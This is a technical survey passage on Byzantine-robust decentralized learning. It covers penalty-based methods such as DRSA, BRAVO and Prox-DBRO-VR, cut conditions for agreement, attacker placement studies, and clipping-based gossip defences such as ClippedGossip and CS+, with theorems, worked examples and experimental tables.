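Theorem 1 of Peng, Li and Ling gives a weight from which the penalised solution equals the consensus optimum at every honest node, provided that nobody attacks. It assumes strongly convex losses. The consensus threshold is

λ0 = (√|R| / σmin(A)) × the largest value of ‖∇f_i(x*)‖∞ among the honest nodes i.

Here |R| is the number of honest nodes, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector. The incidence matrix A of the honest network has a row for each node and a column for each link, with −1 and +1 marking the link's two ends and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest non-zero singular value, σmin(A), is the square root of the algebraic connectivity. RSA's threshold for the ℓ1 norm would be the largest gradient entry, so only the graph factor √|R| / σmin(A) is new.

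The formula follows from a balance of forces, as RSA's threshold does. When all honest nodes hold x*, a link can exert any force from −λ to λ on each parameter, with opposite signs at its two ends. These forces have to offset every node's gradient. For a single parameter, let g be the list of the honest nodes' gradients and h the list of forces on the links. The balance requires

Ah = −g.

The honest gradients at x* sum to zero and the network is connected, so this equation has a solution, and the shortest one has length at most ‖g‖/σmin(A). The length of g is at most √|R| times its largest entry. No single force exceeds the length of the whole list of forces, so λ = λ0 is enough for every link. This value can be larger than necessary because the argument replaces the largest force by the length of the list. In the three-node example, the formula gives 5.2, although 3 is enough.

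The table shows the graph factor for ten honest nodes in several arrangements. The last column gives its square.

| Network of ten honest nodes | Algebraic connectivity | Graph factor | Square of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to one another | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Star with one node at the centre | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Ring | 0.38 | 5.1 | 26 |
| Two fully linked groups of five, joined by one link | 0.30 | 5.8 | 34 |
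| Line | 0.10 | 10.1 | 102 |

The ring has a lower factor than the network of two groups, despite having 10 links rather than 21, because two links connect its halves and only one connects the two groups. The factor grows with the length of a line, reaching about 318 for 100 nodes, but stays at 1 in a fully linked network of any size.

As in RSA, heterogeneity raises the threshold through the gradients at x*, and no node can calculate λ0 before training. *Prox-DBRO-VR* (2023), a later penalty method for networks, has a similar sufficient weight that also depends on the graph. It describes the sufficiently large weight as a theoretical tool and notes that one can tune the weight by hand in practice.

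### The error floor

Theorem 2 covers training under attack. Let D be the squared distance between the honest nodes' models and the penalised solution, added up over all honest nodes. With steps that shrink over time, training reduces the expected value of D to an error floor of

λ²d Σ b_i² / (εη).

Here d is the number of parameters, b_i is the number of attackers among node i's neighbours, and the sum runs over the honest nodes. The constants ε and η depend on the smoothness and strong convexity of the losses, and η + ε cannot exceed a limit set by the honest node with the least favourable loss. When λ is at least λ0, the floor also applies to the distance from the consensus optimum. When λ is smaller than λ0, the model bias is added to the floor, as in RSA.

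The formula squares the number of attacking neighbours, so the sum depends on which honest nodes the attackers are linked to. Four attackers linked only to the same honest node contribute 16 to the sum. If each is linked to a different honest node, they contribute 4. An attacker linked to ten honest nodes that have no other attacking neighbour contributes 10.

The factor d arises because the attackers act on each parameter separately. With the same λ, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would have a floor 1,000 times as high. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the threshold depends on the largest entry of the gradients, and individual entries are often smaller in large models.

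At λ = λ0 the floor contains the square of the graph factor. If the data are equally heterogeneous and each node has the same number of attacking neighbours, the floor is therefore about 102 times as high for ten honest nodes on a line as for ten that are all linked. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an attacker in a sparse network usually has fewer links. If a single attacker is linked to all ten nodes of the full network but to only one node on the line, Σ b_i² is 10 in the full network and 1 on the line, and the line's floor is still about ten times as high.

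Like RSA's theorem, this result holds for any number of attackers as long as the honest nodes stay connected, but for the same reasons as with RSA, it does not remove the need for an honest majority.

### Random batches and constant steps

With shrinking steps, the distance approaches its floor only in proportion to 1/k, where k counts the rounds. A constant step size is faster at first, because the part of the error that depends on the starting models then shrinks by the same percentage in every round. In exchange, the final error contains an additional

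(α/η) Σ [32λ²r_i²d + 4λ²b_i²d + 2δ_i²],

where r_i is the number of honest neighbours of node i and δ_i² bounds the variance of its batch gradients. The term with r_i is present even if nobody attacks. The sign function always has full strength, so nodes that are close together keep jumping past one another instead of settling. The whole expression is proportional to the step size α and disappears as the steps shrink.

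Peng and colleagues illustrated the effect of random batches with four fully linked nodes, including one attacker that sent large random numbers. The honest nodes each held 10,000 numbers and tried to find the average. They ended up far from the right answer with small batches and closer with larger ones, which required more computation.

The 2023 paper therefore introduces two methods, BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG, that remove the term with δ_i² without larger batches. In BRAVO-SAGA, each node stores the latest gradient it has computed for each of its J training examples. When it picks an example, it computes

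new gradient − stored gradient for the same example + average of all stored gradients.

On average over the possible picks, this equals the gradient on all the node's data. Its random error fades as the model settles, because the new and stored gradients become alike. BRAVO-LSVRG compares the new gradient with one computed at an earlier reference model, so it needs no table of stored gradients. The node replaces the reference model with probability 1/J per round. BRAVO-LSVRG roughly doubles the number of gradients to compute. Neither method changes the penalty, so the attackers' part of the floor stays the same.

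The guaranteed convergence is slow because the theorem requires a step size of at most η/(12L²J), where L is the smoothness constant of the losses. With 600 examples per node, the guaranteed error takes at least 20,000 rounds to halve, even if the losses have the most favourable possible shape. The experiments used a constant step size of 0.01, chosen without regard to this limit.

### Networks whose links change

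Links between phones or vehicles can drop and reconnect, so Peng, Li and Ling also analysed networks that change from round to round. Part of the error floor they proved for this case comes from honest neighbours, and it remains even with no attackers and arbitrarily small step sizes.

The balance of forces described above suggests why links that change between rounds are difficult to handle. At the consensus optimum, each honest node stays in place because the forces on its links offset its gradient. If some of these links are missing in a round, the remaining ones may not be able to offset the gradient, and the nodes drift apart. A proof that treats each round separately then has to count the pull of honest neighbours as a disturbance.

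The first paper by Ben-Ameur and colleagues suggests that the term is not always necessary. In one version of their method, a random node wakes up in each round and contacts one random neighbour, so only one link is active at a time. They proved that with shrinking steps and no attackers, the nodes still converge to the exact solution of a penalised problem. In a fully linked network, that solution is the true average if λ is large enough. Because each link is rarely active, λ has to be about 20 times as large for 20 nodes as it would if all links were active in every round. Random changes can evidently average out, though the result covers only one number per node and this way of drawing links at random.

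### Experiments with 30 and 100 nodes

In 2020 Peng, Li and Ling tested their method on networks of 30 nodes, of which 3 or 6 were attackers. They used both identically distributed and heterogeneous data, and let the links change during training. The method withstood the attacks and did better than the methods they compared it with.

In the larger 2023 experiments, Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 nodes, 20 of them attackers, and linked each pair with probability one half. They compared DRSA and the two BRAVO methods with ordinary decentralised training and with ByRDiE and BRIDGE, in which each node takes a trimmed mean of its neighbours' models. The penalty weights in the table are for the BRAVO methods.

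| Attack | Data | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Similar | 0.005 | All methods work well, though ByRDiE is slower |
| Random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 | Similar | 0.005 | Ordinary training fails; all robust methods work, with BRAVO fastest and most accurate |
| True model times −4 | Similar | 0.0001 | Ordinary training fails; all robust methods work, with BRAVO fastest and most accurate |
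| Copying the model of one honest node | One class per node | 0.02 | DRSA and BRAVO come close to the best possible 80%; ByRDiE and BRIDGE fail |

The last test gives the strongest evidence for the penalty, as a similar one did for RSA. Each class of images belonged to ten nodes, and the attackers held the images of two classes, so no method could get more than about 80% of the test images right. A trimmed mean discards values that few neighbours share, including what a node could have learned here about other classes. The penalty methods give every neighbour equal influence, and they kept almost all of this information.

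Variance reduction made more difference on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, where the batch gradients varied less. In a direct measurement of distance from the optimum, the BRAVO methods converged faster than DRSA with shrinking step sizes and ended closer to it than DRSA with constant step sizes.

The penalty weight, λ, was again a weak point. As in the RSA experiments, Peng and colleagues changed it to suit the attack, here by a factor of up to 200. In the copying test, accuracy or speed was worse when λ was ten times higher or lower than 0.02.

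The networks were also easy for this type of method. With 80 honest nodes and half of all possible links, the graph factor is typically about 1.7, close to the ideal value of 1. An honest node had about 40 honest neighbours and 10 attacking ones, so few nodes were in the position of the first node in the three-node example. The paper reports the accuracy of one randomly chosen honest node, although it also tracks how much the honest models differ. The theorems predict the highest floors for lines, rings and networks with a single link between two groups, but the 2023 tests included none of these.

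## Why a network penalty protects less than a server penalty

With or without a server, the penalty weight λ limits the influence an attacker has through each link. The guarantee is still much weaker in a network, because a network often needs a larger λ and an attacker there can have many links.

### The exact condition for agreement

The 2020 threshold, with its factor √|R| / σmin(A), is large enough to make honest nodes agree but often larger than necessary. Ben-Ameur and colleagues proved an exact condition on groups of nodes for single numbers, and it also holds for models under the ℓ1 norm. This norm sums the differences in each parameter, so each parameter can be checked separately. Let g_i be the entry for one parameter in honest node i's gradient at the consensus optimum x*. These entries sum to zero over all honest nodes. The honest models can all stay at x* if forces of at most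 λ on the honest links offset every g_i.

Take any group S of honest nodes and add up the forces on its members. A link inside the group pulls its two ends with equal and opposite forces, so it adds nothing to the total. Each link that leaves the group adds at most λ. Agreement therefore requires, for every group S,

|Σ g_i over the nodes i in S| ≤ λ × (number of honest links leaving S).

This cut condition is also sufficient. We can treat the gradient entries as amounts of water. Nodes with a positive entry put water into the network, nodes with a negative entry take it out, and every link is a pipe that carries at most λ in either direction. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the pipes can carry all the water unless some group of nodes has more to send out than its outgoing pipes can take. The cut condition rules out such a group, and the resulting flows are the forces that hold the models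 in place. *On the Duality between Network Flows and Network Lasso* (Jung, 2019) also interprets λ as a factor that scales the capacity of every link.

Not every group needs checking. Ben-Ameur and colleagues showed that groups that are connected and contain at most half of the nodes are enough.

With the Euclidean norm, the corresponding condition is necessary but no longer sufficient, because the forces are vectors and can point in different directions. Suppose three fully linked nodes have gradients of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. Each node has two links, so the condition requires only λ ≥ 0.5, but the forces can offset the gradients only if λ is at least 1/√3, or about 0.58.

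A server can be treated as one more honest node, with the loss f_0 and one link to each client. A group of k clients then has k outgoing links, and its summed gradient is at most k times the largest single one. If every client meets the condition on its own, every group of clients does too. A group that includes the server has the same outgoing links as the clients outside it, and its gradients add up to the same amount with the opposite sign. All the conditions therefore reduce to

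λ ≥ the largest |g_i| among the honest clients,

which is RSA's threshold for the ℓ1 norm. Without a server, a group can gain members, and with them a larger summed gradient, without gaining any outgoing links.

### Ten honest nodes and one attacker

Suppose five honest nodes have the loss ½(x − 1)² and five have the loss ½(x + 1)². The consensus optimum is 0, where the gradients are −1 and 1.

With a server that has no loss of its own, λ = 1 is enough for agreement. One attacker can then pull the server's value up with a force of 1, which moves it from 0 to 0.2. At 0.2, the five clients with their minimum at 1 pull upwards with 0.8 each, or 4 in total. The other five are 1.2 away from their minimum, so they reach the cap and pull downwards with 1 each, or 5 in total. The attacker's force makes up the difference. Raising λ to 10/9 would limit the shift to 1/9.

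Without a server, suppose the nodes form two fully linked groups of five, one for each loss, with a single link between the groups. Each group's gradients add up to 5 in size, and only one link leaves the group, so λ must be at least 5. With λ = 5, an attacker linked to all ten nodes can pull each one upwards with a force of 5 by sending it a very large number.

Forces between honest nodes cancel in the total, so only the ten losses resist the attacker's combined force of 50. If all nodes hold the value x, the losses pull back with a total force of 10x, which gives x = 5. The nodes can agree on this value only if the forces on each one balance. On a node with its minimum at 1, the loss pulls down with force 4 and the attacker pushes up with force 5, leaving 1 upwards. On a node with its minimum at −1, the loss pulls down with force 6, leaving 1 downwards. The link between the groups must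 balance a total of 5, which is exactly what it can carry, so the nodes agree at x = 5.

The attacker moved the network 25 times as far as it moved the server. If each node had trained alone, it would have ended up only 1 away from the consensus optimum.

The table compares several arrangements of the same ten nodes, each with the smallest λ that makes the honest nodes agree when nobody attacks.

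| Arrangement | λ | Attacker's links | Effect of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 | The server moves to 0.2 |
| All nodes linked to one another | 0.2 | 10 | All nodes move to 0.2 |
| Two groups with five separate links between them | 1 | 10 | All nodes move to 1 |
| Two groups with one link between them | 5 | 1 | One group moves to 1 and the other stays at 0 |
| Two groups with one link between them | 5 | 10 | All nodes move to 5 |

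The fully linked network does as well as the server at these weights, but it needs 45 honest links instead of 10. The gap between a server and two groups joined by one link widens as the groups grow. With m nodes in each group, λ has to be m, and an attacker with a link to every node moves them all to m. With a server and λ = 1, the attacker moves the server only to 1/m. For two groups of 50, the shifts are 50 and 0.02.

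### Where the extra error comes from

Much of the gap comes from bottlenecks in the network. Since λ is the same on every link, one bottleneck between two groups raises the force that attackers can exert everywhere.

A bottleneck matters only if the data differ on its two sides. Suppose one of the two groups contains three nodes with their minimum at 1 and two with their minimum at −1, and the other group has the reverse. Each group's gradients then sum to only 1 in absolute value, so λ = 1 is enough. On a ring of ten nodes, λ has to be 2.5 if similar nodes are next to each other but only 0.5 if the two kinds alternate. The 2020 formula gives 5.1 for both rings because it uses only the largest gradient entry, not where the gradients occur.

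Giving each link its own weight would also help. If the link between the two groups has a weight of 5 and every other link has a weight of 1, the honest nodes still agree, and the attacker moves them to 1 instead of 5. But the nodes would have to know which link is the bottleneck and that both of its ends are honest, because an attacker at one end would gain a stronger pull.

An attacker also exerts force once for every honest neighbour, and it can send each neighbour a different message. In the example, it could send a large positive number to the group with its minimum at 1 and a large negative number to the other group. With λ = 5, the groups then settle at 5 and −5. Their average is still 0, so tracking only the average would not reveal the attack.

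A smaller λ does not solve this problem. For any positive λ, including values above 5, the same attack leaves the two groups at 1 + 0.8λ and −(1 + 0.8λ), further from the optimum than if every node had trained alone. No positive λ therefore gives a better worst case than no cooperation. This happens even though ten of the eleven participants are honest and every honest node has at least four honest neighbours and only one attacker as a neighbour. Gossip methods also fail when too many attackers surround a poorly connected network, as the next section explains.

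With a server, an attacker cannot divide the honest clients in this way, because it can act only on the server's model and all clients receive the same copy. In a network, each node compares its model with those of its neighbours, including any attackers.

The lack of a common model also makes random errors harder to control. Peng and colleagues point out that honest nodes compute their gradients at different models, so the gradients differ more than they would because of the data alone.

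### How low the error can go for a given weight

The ten nodes in the example use exact gradients. With random batches, BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG remove the error due to gradient noise, but a term that shrinks with the step size and a separate error floor caused by the attackers remain. This floor is of order λ²d Σ b_i², where d is the number of parameters and b_i is the number of attackers among node i's neighbours.

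Peng and colleagues proved that this floor is the best possible order for a particular class of methods. The class consists of methods for the ℓ1 total variation problem that meet these conditions:

- All honest nodes start from the same model.
- Each honest node picks its training examples independently and uniformly at random.
- A node's model always equals its starting model plus a linear combination of the directions it has computed so far.
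- Each direction is an estimate of the node's gradient plus λ times the sum of the signs of the differences between its model and all the messages it receives.

Each node's gradient estimate must be correct on average and must be a linear combination of gradients of the node's own examples at its current and past models. DRSA and both BRAVO methods belong to the class if all nodes start from the same model. The class excludes methods that discard or shorten some of the messages, methods with a Huber penalty, and the ADMM algorithm of Ben-Ameur and colleagues, in which nodes keep a running total for each link.

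The theorem states that every method in the class has a squared error of at least order λ²d Σ b_i² for some strongly convex and smooth losses and some connected honest network. The proof constructs a case in which the models never move. Every honest node has b attacking neighbours and the loss ½x² − λbx, which is smallest at x = λb. All nodes start at 0, where each node's gradient is −λb. The attackers send negative numbers, so their sign terms add +λb and cancel the gradient. The honest neighbours hold the same value as each other, so they contribute nothing. Every update direction is therefore zero in every round, and each node stays λb away from the optimum. With d parameters, the same construction applies to each.

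In the ten-node example with one link between the groups, the attacker with ten links also causes a total squared error of exactly λ²d Σ b_i². This expression equals 25 × 10 = 250, and each of the ten nodes is 5 away from the optimum, which gives 10 × 5² = 250.

The proof does not depend on heterogeneous data. Its honest nodes all have the same loss, so their consensus threshold is zero and each could find the optimum by training alone. Peng and colleagues describe λ in the lower bound as representing heterogeneity, but the theorem only gives the lower bound for a given λ. The cut condition determines how large λ must be. The theorem also does not apply to methods that do not use the penalty, and Peng and colleagues leave the lower bound for the original problem open.

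The BRAVO methods also do not reach the optimal order at every step size. Their guarantee matches the lower bound if the steps are small enough, or if the squared number of honest neighbours, summed over nodes, is close to the same sum for attackers, Σ b_i². In the experiments with 100 nodes, the honest sum was about 15 times the attacker sum, so the match depended on small steps.

### Sparse models and any share of attackers

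Some applications need a model in which most parameters are exactly zero. Adding a multiple of ‖x‖₁ to the objective is a common way to get one, but the BRAVO proofs do not cover this term because it is not differentiable where a parameter is zero. *Prox-DBRO-VR* extends the penalty approach to such terms and to penalties based on any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

In each round, a node first takes a step with a variance-reduced gradient and the capped pulls of its neighbours. If this leads to the model y, the node then replaces y with the x that minimises

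g(x) + ‖x − y‖²/(2α),

where g is the term with the kink and α is the step size. For g(x) = β‖x‖₁, this moves every parameter towards zero by αβ and sets it to exactly zero if it was closer than that. This second step never increases the distance between two models, so it cannot amplify an attacker's influence.

The resulting error floor again grows with λ²d Σ b_i². The weight that the proof requires for agreement is much larger than in the earlier work, however:

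λ ≥ |R|^(3/2) √(number of honest links) / σmin(A) × the largest gradient entry at x*.

For the two groups of five with one link between them, this formula gives a λ of about 265. The 2020 formula gives 5.8, and the cut condition shows that 5 is enough. Since the floor grows with λ², a network that used 265 instead of 5 would have a floor about 2,800 times as high.

Like the 2020 theory, this one requires only that the honest nodes form a connected network. An earlier method for single numbers needed more paths between any two honest nodes than there were attackers. The dumbbell, two well-connected groups joined by a thin link, is *Prox-DBRO-VR*'s example of a network that the weaker requirement allows and the older one may exclude. The ten-node example is a dumbbell, so the weaker requirement allows a network in which one attacker can do more harm than training alone would.

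The theory also allows attackers to make up any fixed share of the network. If ten attackers are each linked to all ten honest nodes in the dumbbell, they can move every honest node to 50. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the error is finite.

The experiments trained a sparse softmax classifier on MNIST over randomly generated networks. In a zero-sum attack, the attackers chose their messages so that a node averaging its neighbours' models would end up at zero. In a Gaussian attack, they sent an average of honest models plus random noise with a standard deviation of 30. The table gives test accuracy in percent after 150 passes over the data.

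| Method | Zero-sum attack, 5 of 30 nodes | Gaussian attack, 8 of 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Prox-DBRO-SAGA | 91.55 | 91.97 |
| Prox-DBRO-LSVRG | 91.37 | 91.65 |
| The 2020 penalty method | 87.89 | 88.56 |
| Geometric median | 89.99 | 90.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.65 | 90.01 |

All the comparison methods in the table also used the step for sparse models. The 2020 method has the same kind of penalty as the two new methods, but it scored below the geometric median and the trimmed mean. The new methods' lead therefore probably comes more from variance reduction than from the penalty.

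Under the zero-sum attack, the penalty methods also left the honest models further apart than the geometric median and the trimmed mean did. The measure of disagreement was 0.04 for Prox-DBRO-SAGA, 4.5 for Prox-DBRO-LSVRG and 93 for the 2020 method, compared with less than 0.004 for the other two.

The weights were again chosen by hand for each attack. They ranged from about 0.0004, when attackers sent the same large value everywhere, to 0.25 under the zero-sum attack.

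### Where attackers sit in the network

In a network, the positions of the clients an attacker controls matter, whereas with a server it makes no difference which clients they are if all clients have equally many examples and similar data. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny et al., 2025) proposes a placement strategy, MaxSpAN-FL, which spreads attackers out so that the regions around them overlap as little as possible.

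Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, instead calculate how strongly a set of attackers can influence honest nodes within a given number of rounds. A matrix W holds the weight that each node gives to every other when it averages its neighbours' models. The entries of W² give the influence over two rounds of averaging, those of W³ over three, and so on. To score a set of attackers, they add up the entries from the attackers to the honest nodes over all rounds and divide by the number of honest nodes. A search algorithm adds attackers one at a time, then swaps single nodes as long as the score improves.

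Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this on networks of 50 nodes, 5 of them attackers. The nodes trained a small neural network on MNIST for 30 rounds, using plain averaging. In one attack, the attackers added a large fixed vector to their models. In the other, they planted a backdoor that made the classifier read any image with a small white square as a zero. The table compares random attacker positions with positions chosen by the search. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, and backdoor success is the percentage of marked test images that honest nodes misread as zeros.

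| Network | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, chosen | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully linked groups | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (ten groups with more links between them) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free (a few nodes with many links) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 59.5 |
| Five communities with uneven numbers of links | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 64.7 |
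| Dense core with a sparse periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 |
| Random points linked to nearby points | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 48.9 |

The attackers' position mattered most in networks where some nodes had many more links than others. In those networks, placing attackers at the nodes with the most links reduced accuracy nearly as much as placing them by search. On the network of random points, the same rule reduced accuracy by 15.3 points, about as much as random placement. MaxSpAN-FL, by contrast, did nearly as much damage as the search on the two networks made of equal groups, but less on networks with hubs.

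A defence can also look safer than it is if a test places the attackers where they can do little harm. In the BALANCE defence, each node ignores neighbours whose models differ from its own by more than a set limit, which tightens during training. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the original tests on networks of 20 nodes with 4 attackers. With the original attacker positions, the backdoor succeeded on 39.2% of marked images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. With the same attack and number of attackers, but positions from the search, the rates were 99.8% and 82.4%.

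These tests did not include a disagreement penalty, but the cut condition suggests that the attacker's position also matters with one. An attacker that takes over an existing node removes that node's honest links, which can raise the λ that the remaining nodes need. Suppose two separate links join the two groups of five in the earlier example. If the attacker takes over a node without a link to the other group, the other nine need a λ of 2.2. The attacker has four honest neighbours, so it can shift the nine nodes' average by 1.0. If it takes over a node with a link to the other group, the required λ doubles to 4.4 and the attacker has five honest neighbours, so it can shift the average by 2.5.

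## Clipping neighbours' messages, 2022 to 2025

Another group of defences for networks without a server changes how a node averages its neighbours' models but keeps the objective the same. One of them, ClippedGossip, caps the length of each difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own. This amounts to a disagreement penalty when the cap is fixed. Adapting the cap to the data removes the attackers' influence as the honest nodes come to agree, which a fixed penalty cannot do.

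### Gossip averaging

For models, the gossip averaging described earlier takes the form

x_i ← Σ W_ij x_j.

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours, with positive weights W_ij that add up to 1. Two honest neighbours give each other the same weight, so the average of the honest models does not change. In training, every node takes a gradient step on its own loss before averaging.

Nodes can choose such weights locally. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, two neighbours with d_i and d_j links use the weight 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1). An attacker can increase its weight by reporting fewer links than it has, but its weight at node i never exceeds 1/(d_i + 1).

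The spectral gap γ measures how fast gossip converges. Without attackers, each round reduces the distance between the models and their average by at least a fraction γ. The gap is 1 if every pair of nodes is linked and all weights are equal, and 0 if the network is disconnected. If every link has the same small weight, γ is that weight times the graph's algebraic connectivity.

### Why server rules do not transfer directly

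*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) identifies two problems with having each node apply a server's robust aggregation rule, such as a median, to the models it receives.

One is disagreement, because each node in a network computes its own result, whereas a server sends the same result to every client. Suppose that, in the previous section's example of two fully linked groups of five joined by one link, one group holds 1 and the other −1. If every node takes the median of its own value and its neighbours', no node ever changes its value, even without an attacker. This is because even the two nodes on the connecting link have five values from their own group and only one from the other.

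*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) reports the same effect in training. The experiment had no attackers and used two groups of ten nodes joined by one link. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the first group's average model reached only about 50% accuracy, because its nodes ignored the single message from the other group. ClippedGossip matched the accuracy of plain gossip.

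The groups still converged to different solutions when their data were similar. On CIFAR-10, the average model within each group exceeded 80% accuracy under both rules, but the average of all nodes' models stayed below 30%.

The other problem is that some nodes influence the result more than others. Suppose three honest nodes in a line hold the numbers 0, 7 and 0, and each repeatedly takes the plain average of its own number and its neighbours'. The middle node's number enters three averages and each outer node's only two, so the nodes agree on 3 instead of the mean of their starting numbers, 2.33. In training, this imbalance gives some nodes' data too much weight. Wu and colleagues show that both problems raise the final error.

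In their test, 10 honest nodes with heterogeneous data faced 2 attackers that flipped the signs of their messages, and each pair of nodes had a link with probability 0.7. The medians and Krum performed poorly. Wu and colleagues' own rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), gave the highest accuracy. A node using IOS starts from symmetric weights and repeatedly discards the model furthest from the weighted average of the remaining models, though never its own. The node needs an estimate of how many of its neighbours are attackers.

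### ClippedGossip and its radius

In ClippedGossip, each node updates its model by

x_i ← x_i + Σ W_ij Clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i).

Clip(z, τ) shortens the vector z to length τ if it is longer and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Node i measures all differences from its own model, the only one certain not to come from an attacker. An attacking neighbour j can therefore move node i's model by at most W_ij τ_i per round.

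The clipping radius τ_i has to balance two errors. Let δ_i be the total weight of node i's attacking neighbours, and let S_i be the sum of W_ij‖x_i − x_j‖² over its honest neighbours. Attackers can shift the node by at most δ_i τ_i. Clipping an honest difference of length a removes a − τ_i, which is never more than a²/τ_i, so the loss from all honest neighbours is at most S_i/τ_i. The two limits are equal at

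τ_i = √(S_i/δ_i),

which is in essence the radius that He and colleagues use in their proofs.

No node can calculate this radius, because doing so would require knowing which neighbours are honest. In practice, He and colleagues suggest computing a similar quantity from the nearest neighbours only. The result is usually a little below the theoretical radius, and they do not prove that this substitute works.

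With the theoretical radius, one round of averaging multiplies the typical distance of the honest models from their starting average by at most

1 − γ + c√δ_max.

Here δ_max is the largest δ_i of any honest node. The constant c is √32, so the result guarantees progress only if δ_max is below γ²/32. He et al. give γ = 0.35 with 10% attackers as an example of provable robustness, but at that γ the guarantee holds only if attackers have less than about 0.4% of the weight at each node.

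For training, they proved that the squared gradient of the average honest loss, itself averaged over the rounds, falls to the order of

δ_max ζ²/γ².

As before, ζ² bounds how much the honest gradients differ. The gradient is taken at the average of the honest models, and these models also converge towards one another. In a fully connected network, γ is 1 and the floor has the same order as the limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for a server. Halving γ quadruples the floor.

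The proof assumes smooth losses but not convex ones, so it can cover neural networks, unlike the guarantees for DRSA and BRAVO. It also assumes that δ_max is at most a small multiple of γ² and that the bound ζ² holds for every possible model. The guarantees for DRSA and BRAVO do not require the ζ² bound.

### ClippedGossip under attack

Lie He and colleagues tested two sparse networks of about ten honest nodes with heterogeneous data and two attackers. ClippedGossip performed best overall across the attacks, followed by the geometric median.

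In another test, five honest nodes with similar data formed a ring, and each also had two attacking neighbours. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes worked. An eleventh attacker then joined, so one node had more attacking than honest neighbours. Both methods always failed in this case, but ClippedGossip still worked.

Clipping did worse when the honest clients formed two groups with few links between them. Accuracy dropped significantly as He and colleagues gave attackers more weight while keeping γ fixed. Under strong attacks, the average of all honest models performed worse than the average of the models within either group, which suggests that the two groups' models had diverged from each other.

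Most of the MNIST experiments used a fixed radius of 1, which the theory does not cover. With two groups of five honest nodes and one attacker per group, radii from 0.1 to 10 gave similar accuracy.

### A fixed radius is a Huber penalty

If all nodes use the same fixed radius τ, a round of clipped averaging is one gradient step on the sum of W_ij h(x_i − x_j) over all links. Here h is τ times the Huber penalty that FRPG uses, with the rounding distance μ equal to τ. For a difference y between two linked models, the gradient of h is Clip(y, τ), which is y up to length τ and beyond that a vector of length τ in the same direction.

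In training, each node also takes a step of size α on its own loss. If the steps are small, the two together approximate gradient descent on

Σ f_i(x_i) + (1/α) Σ W_ij h(x_i − x_j).

The penalty on a link exerts a force of at most λ = W_ij τ/α. In the MNIST experiments τ was 1 and α was 0.01, so λ was 10 for a link with weight 0.1. If α shrinks during training and τ does not, the attackers' maximum force grows without limit. To keep λ constant, τ has to shrink in proportion to α.

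The equivalence requires neighbours to use the same radius. Suppose two linked nodes have radii of 1 and 2 and their models are 1.5 apart. A small change in either model alters the pull on the second node but not on the first, whose pull is already at its maximum. No objective can produce these pulls, because in gradient descent each model must affect the pull on the other equally. Different radii can also shift the average of the honest models even without an attack.

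If the radius changes with the data, training also no longer has a fixed objective, so a proof cannot rely on convergence to a penalised solution. But the attackers' influence shrinks as the honest nodes come to agree, whereas a fixed penalty always lets them pull with the full λ. If all honest neighbours hold the same model as node i, S_i and the theoretical radius are both zero, so attackers cannot move the node.

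### The dual view

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) derived clipping from the requirement that linked nodes have equal models. Its dual approach assigns each link a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a force pulling the models at its two ends together. If node i has the loss ½‖x − a_i‖², its model is a_i plus the sum of the forces its links exert on it.

The forces start at zero. In each round, the force that pulls node i towards node j changes by η(x_j − x_i), where η is a step size. This is gradient descent on the dual problem, whose variables are the forces. For these losses it gives exactly the gossip update. Clipping each change before applying it gives ClippedGossip with a common radius.

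The dual view also explains why a fixed radius does not protect pure averaging. Clipping limits how much a force can change in one round but not how large it can become. In the earlier example with two honest nodes at 0 and a stubborn node at 12, all weights are one third. With a radius of 3, the honest nodes move up by 1 in each of the first nine rounds and then approach 12, so clipping only delays their convergence to the stubborn node's value. A penalty does cap the total force, as does the ADMM algorithm of Ben-Ameur and colleagues.

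The radius therefore has to adapt. Gaucher and colleagues analysed two ways of choosing it for averaging.

- **Global clipping.** All nodes use the same radius, which changes from round to round. Under certain conditions on the network, the honest nodes' total squared distance from the true average never increases. But they have to coordinate the radius, and they may never agree. For example, one honest node may hold 1 while everyone else reports 0. If attackers control more links than that node has honest neighbours, the rule has to treat all its differences as possible attacks, and it stays at 1.
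- **Local clipping.** Each node sets its radius so as to clip twice as many messages as it has attacking neighbours. If the network is well enough connected, all honest nodes reach agreement, although the value may be somewhat wrong.

In simulations with 20 fully connected nodes, both rules withstood the worst attack better than ClippedGossip with a practical clipping radius, except when there was only one attacker. In a sparse grid where each honest node had two attacking neighbours, the global rule stopped all communication.

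### How many attacking neighbours clipping can bear

The same three researchers improved the local rule a year later in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025). With their rule, CS+, averaging is guaranteed to help if 4b < μ2, where b is the largest number of attacking neighbours that any honest node has and μ2 is the algebraic connectivity of the network of honest nodes.

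Under CS+, a node sorts the differences by length and uses the 2b-th largest length as its radius. If b is 1 and the differences have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 50, the radius is 3, and the node shortens the longest difference to 3.

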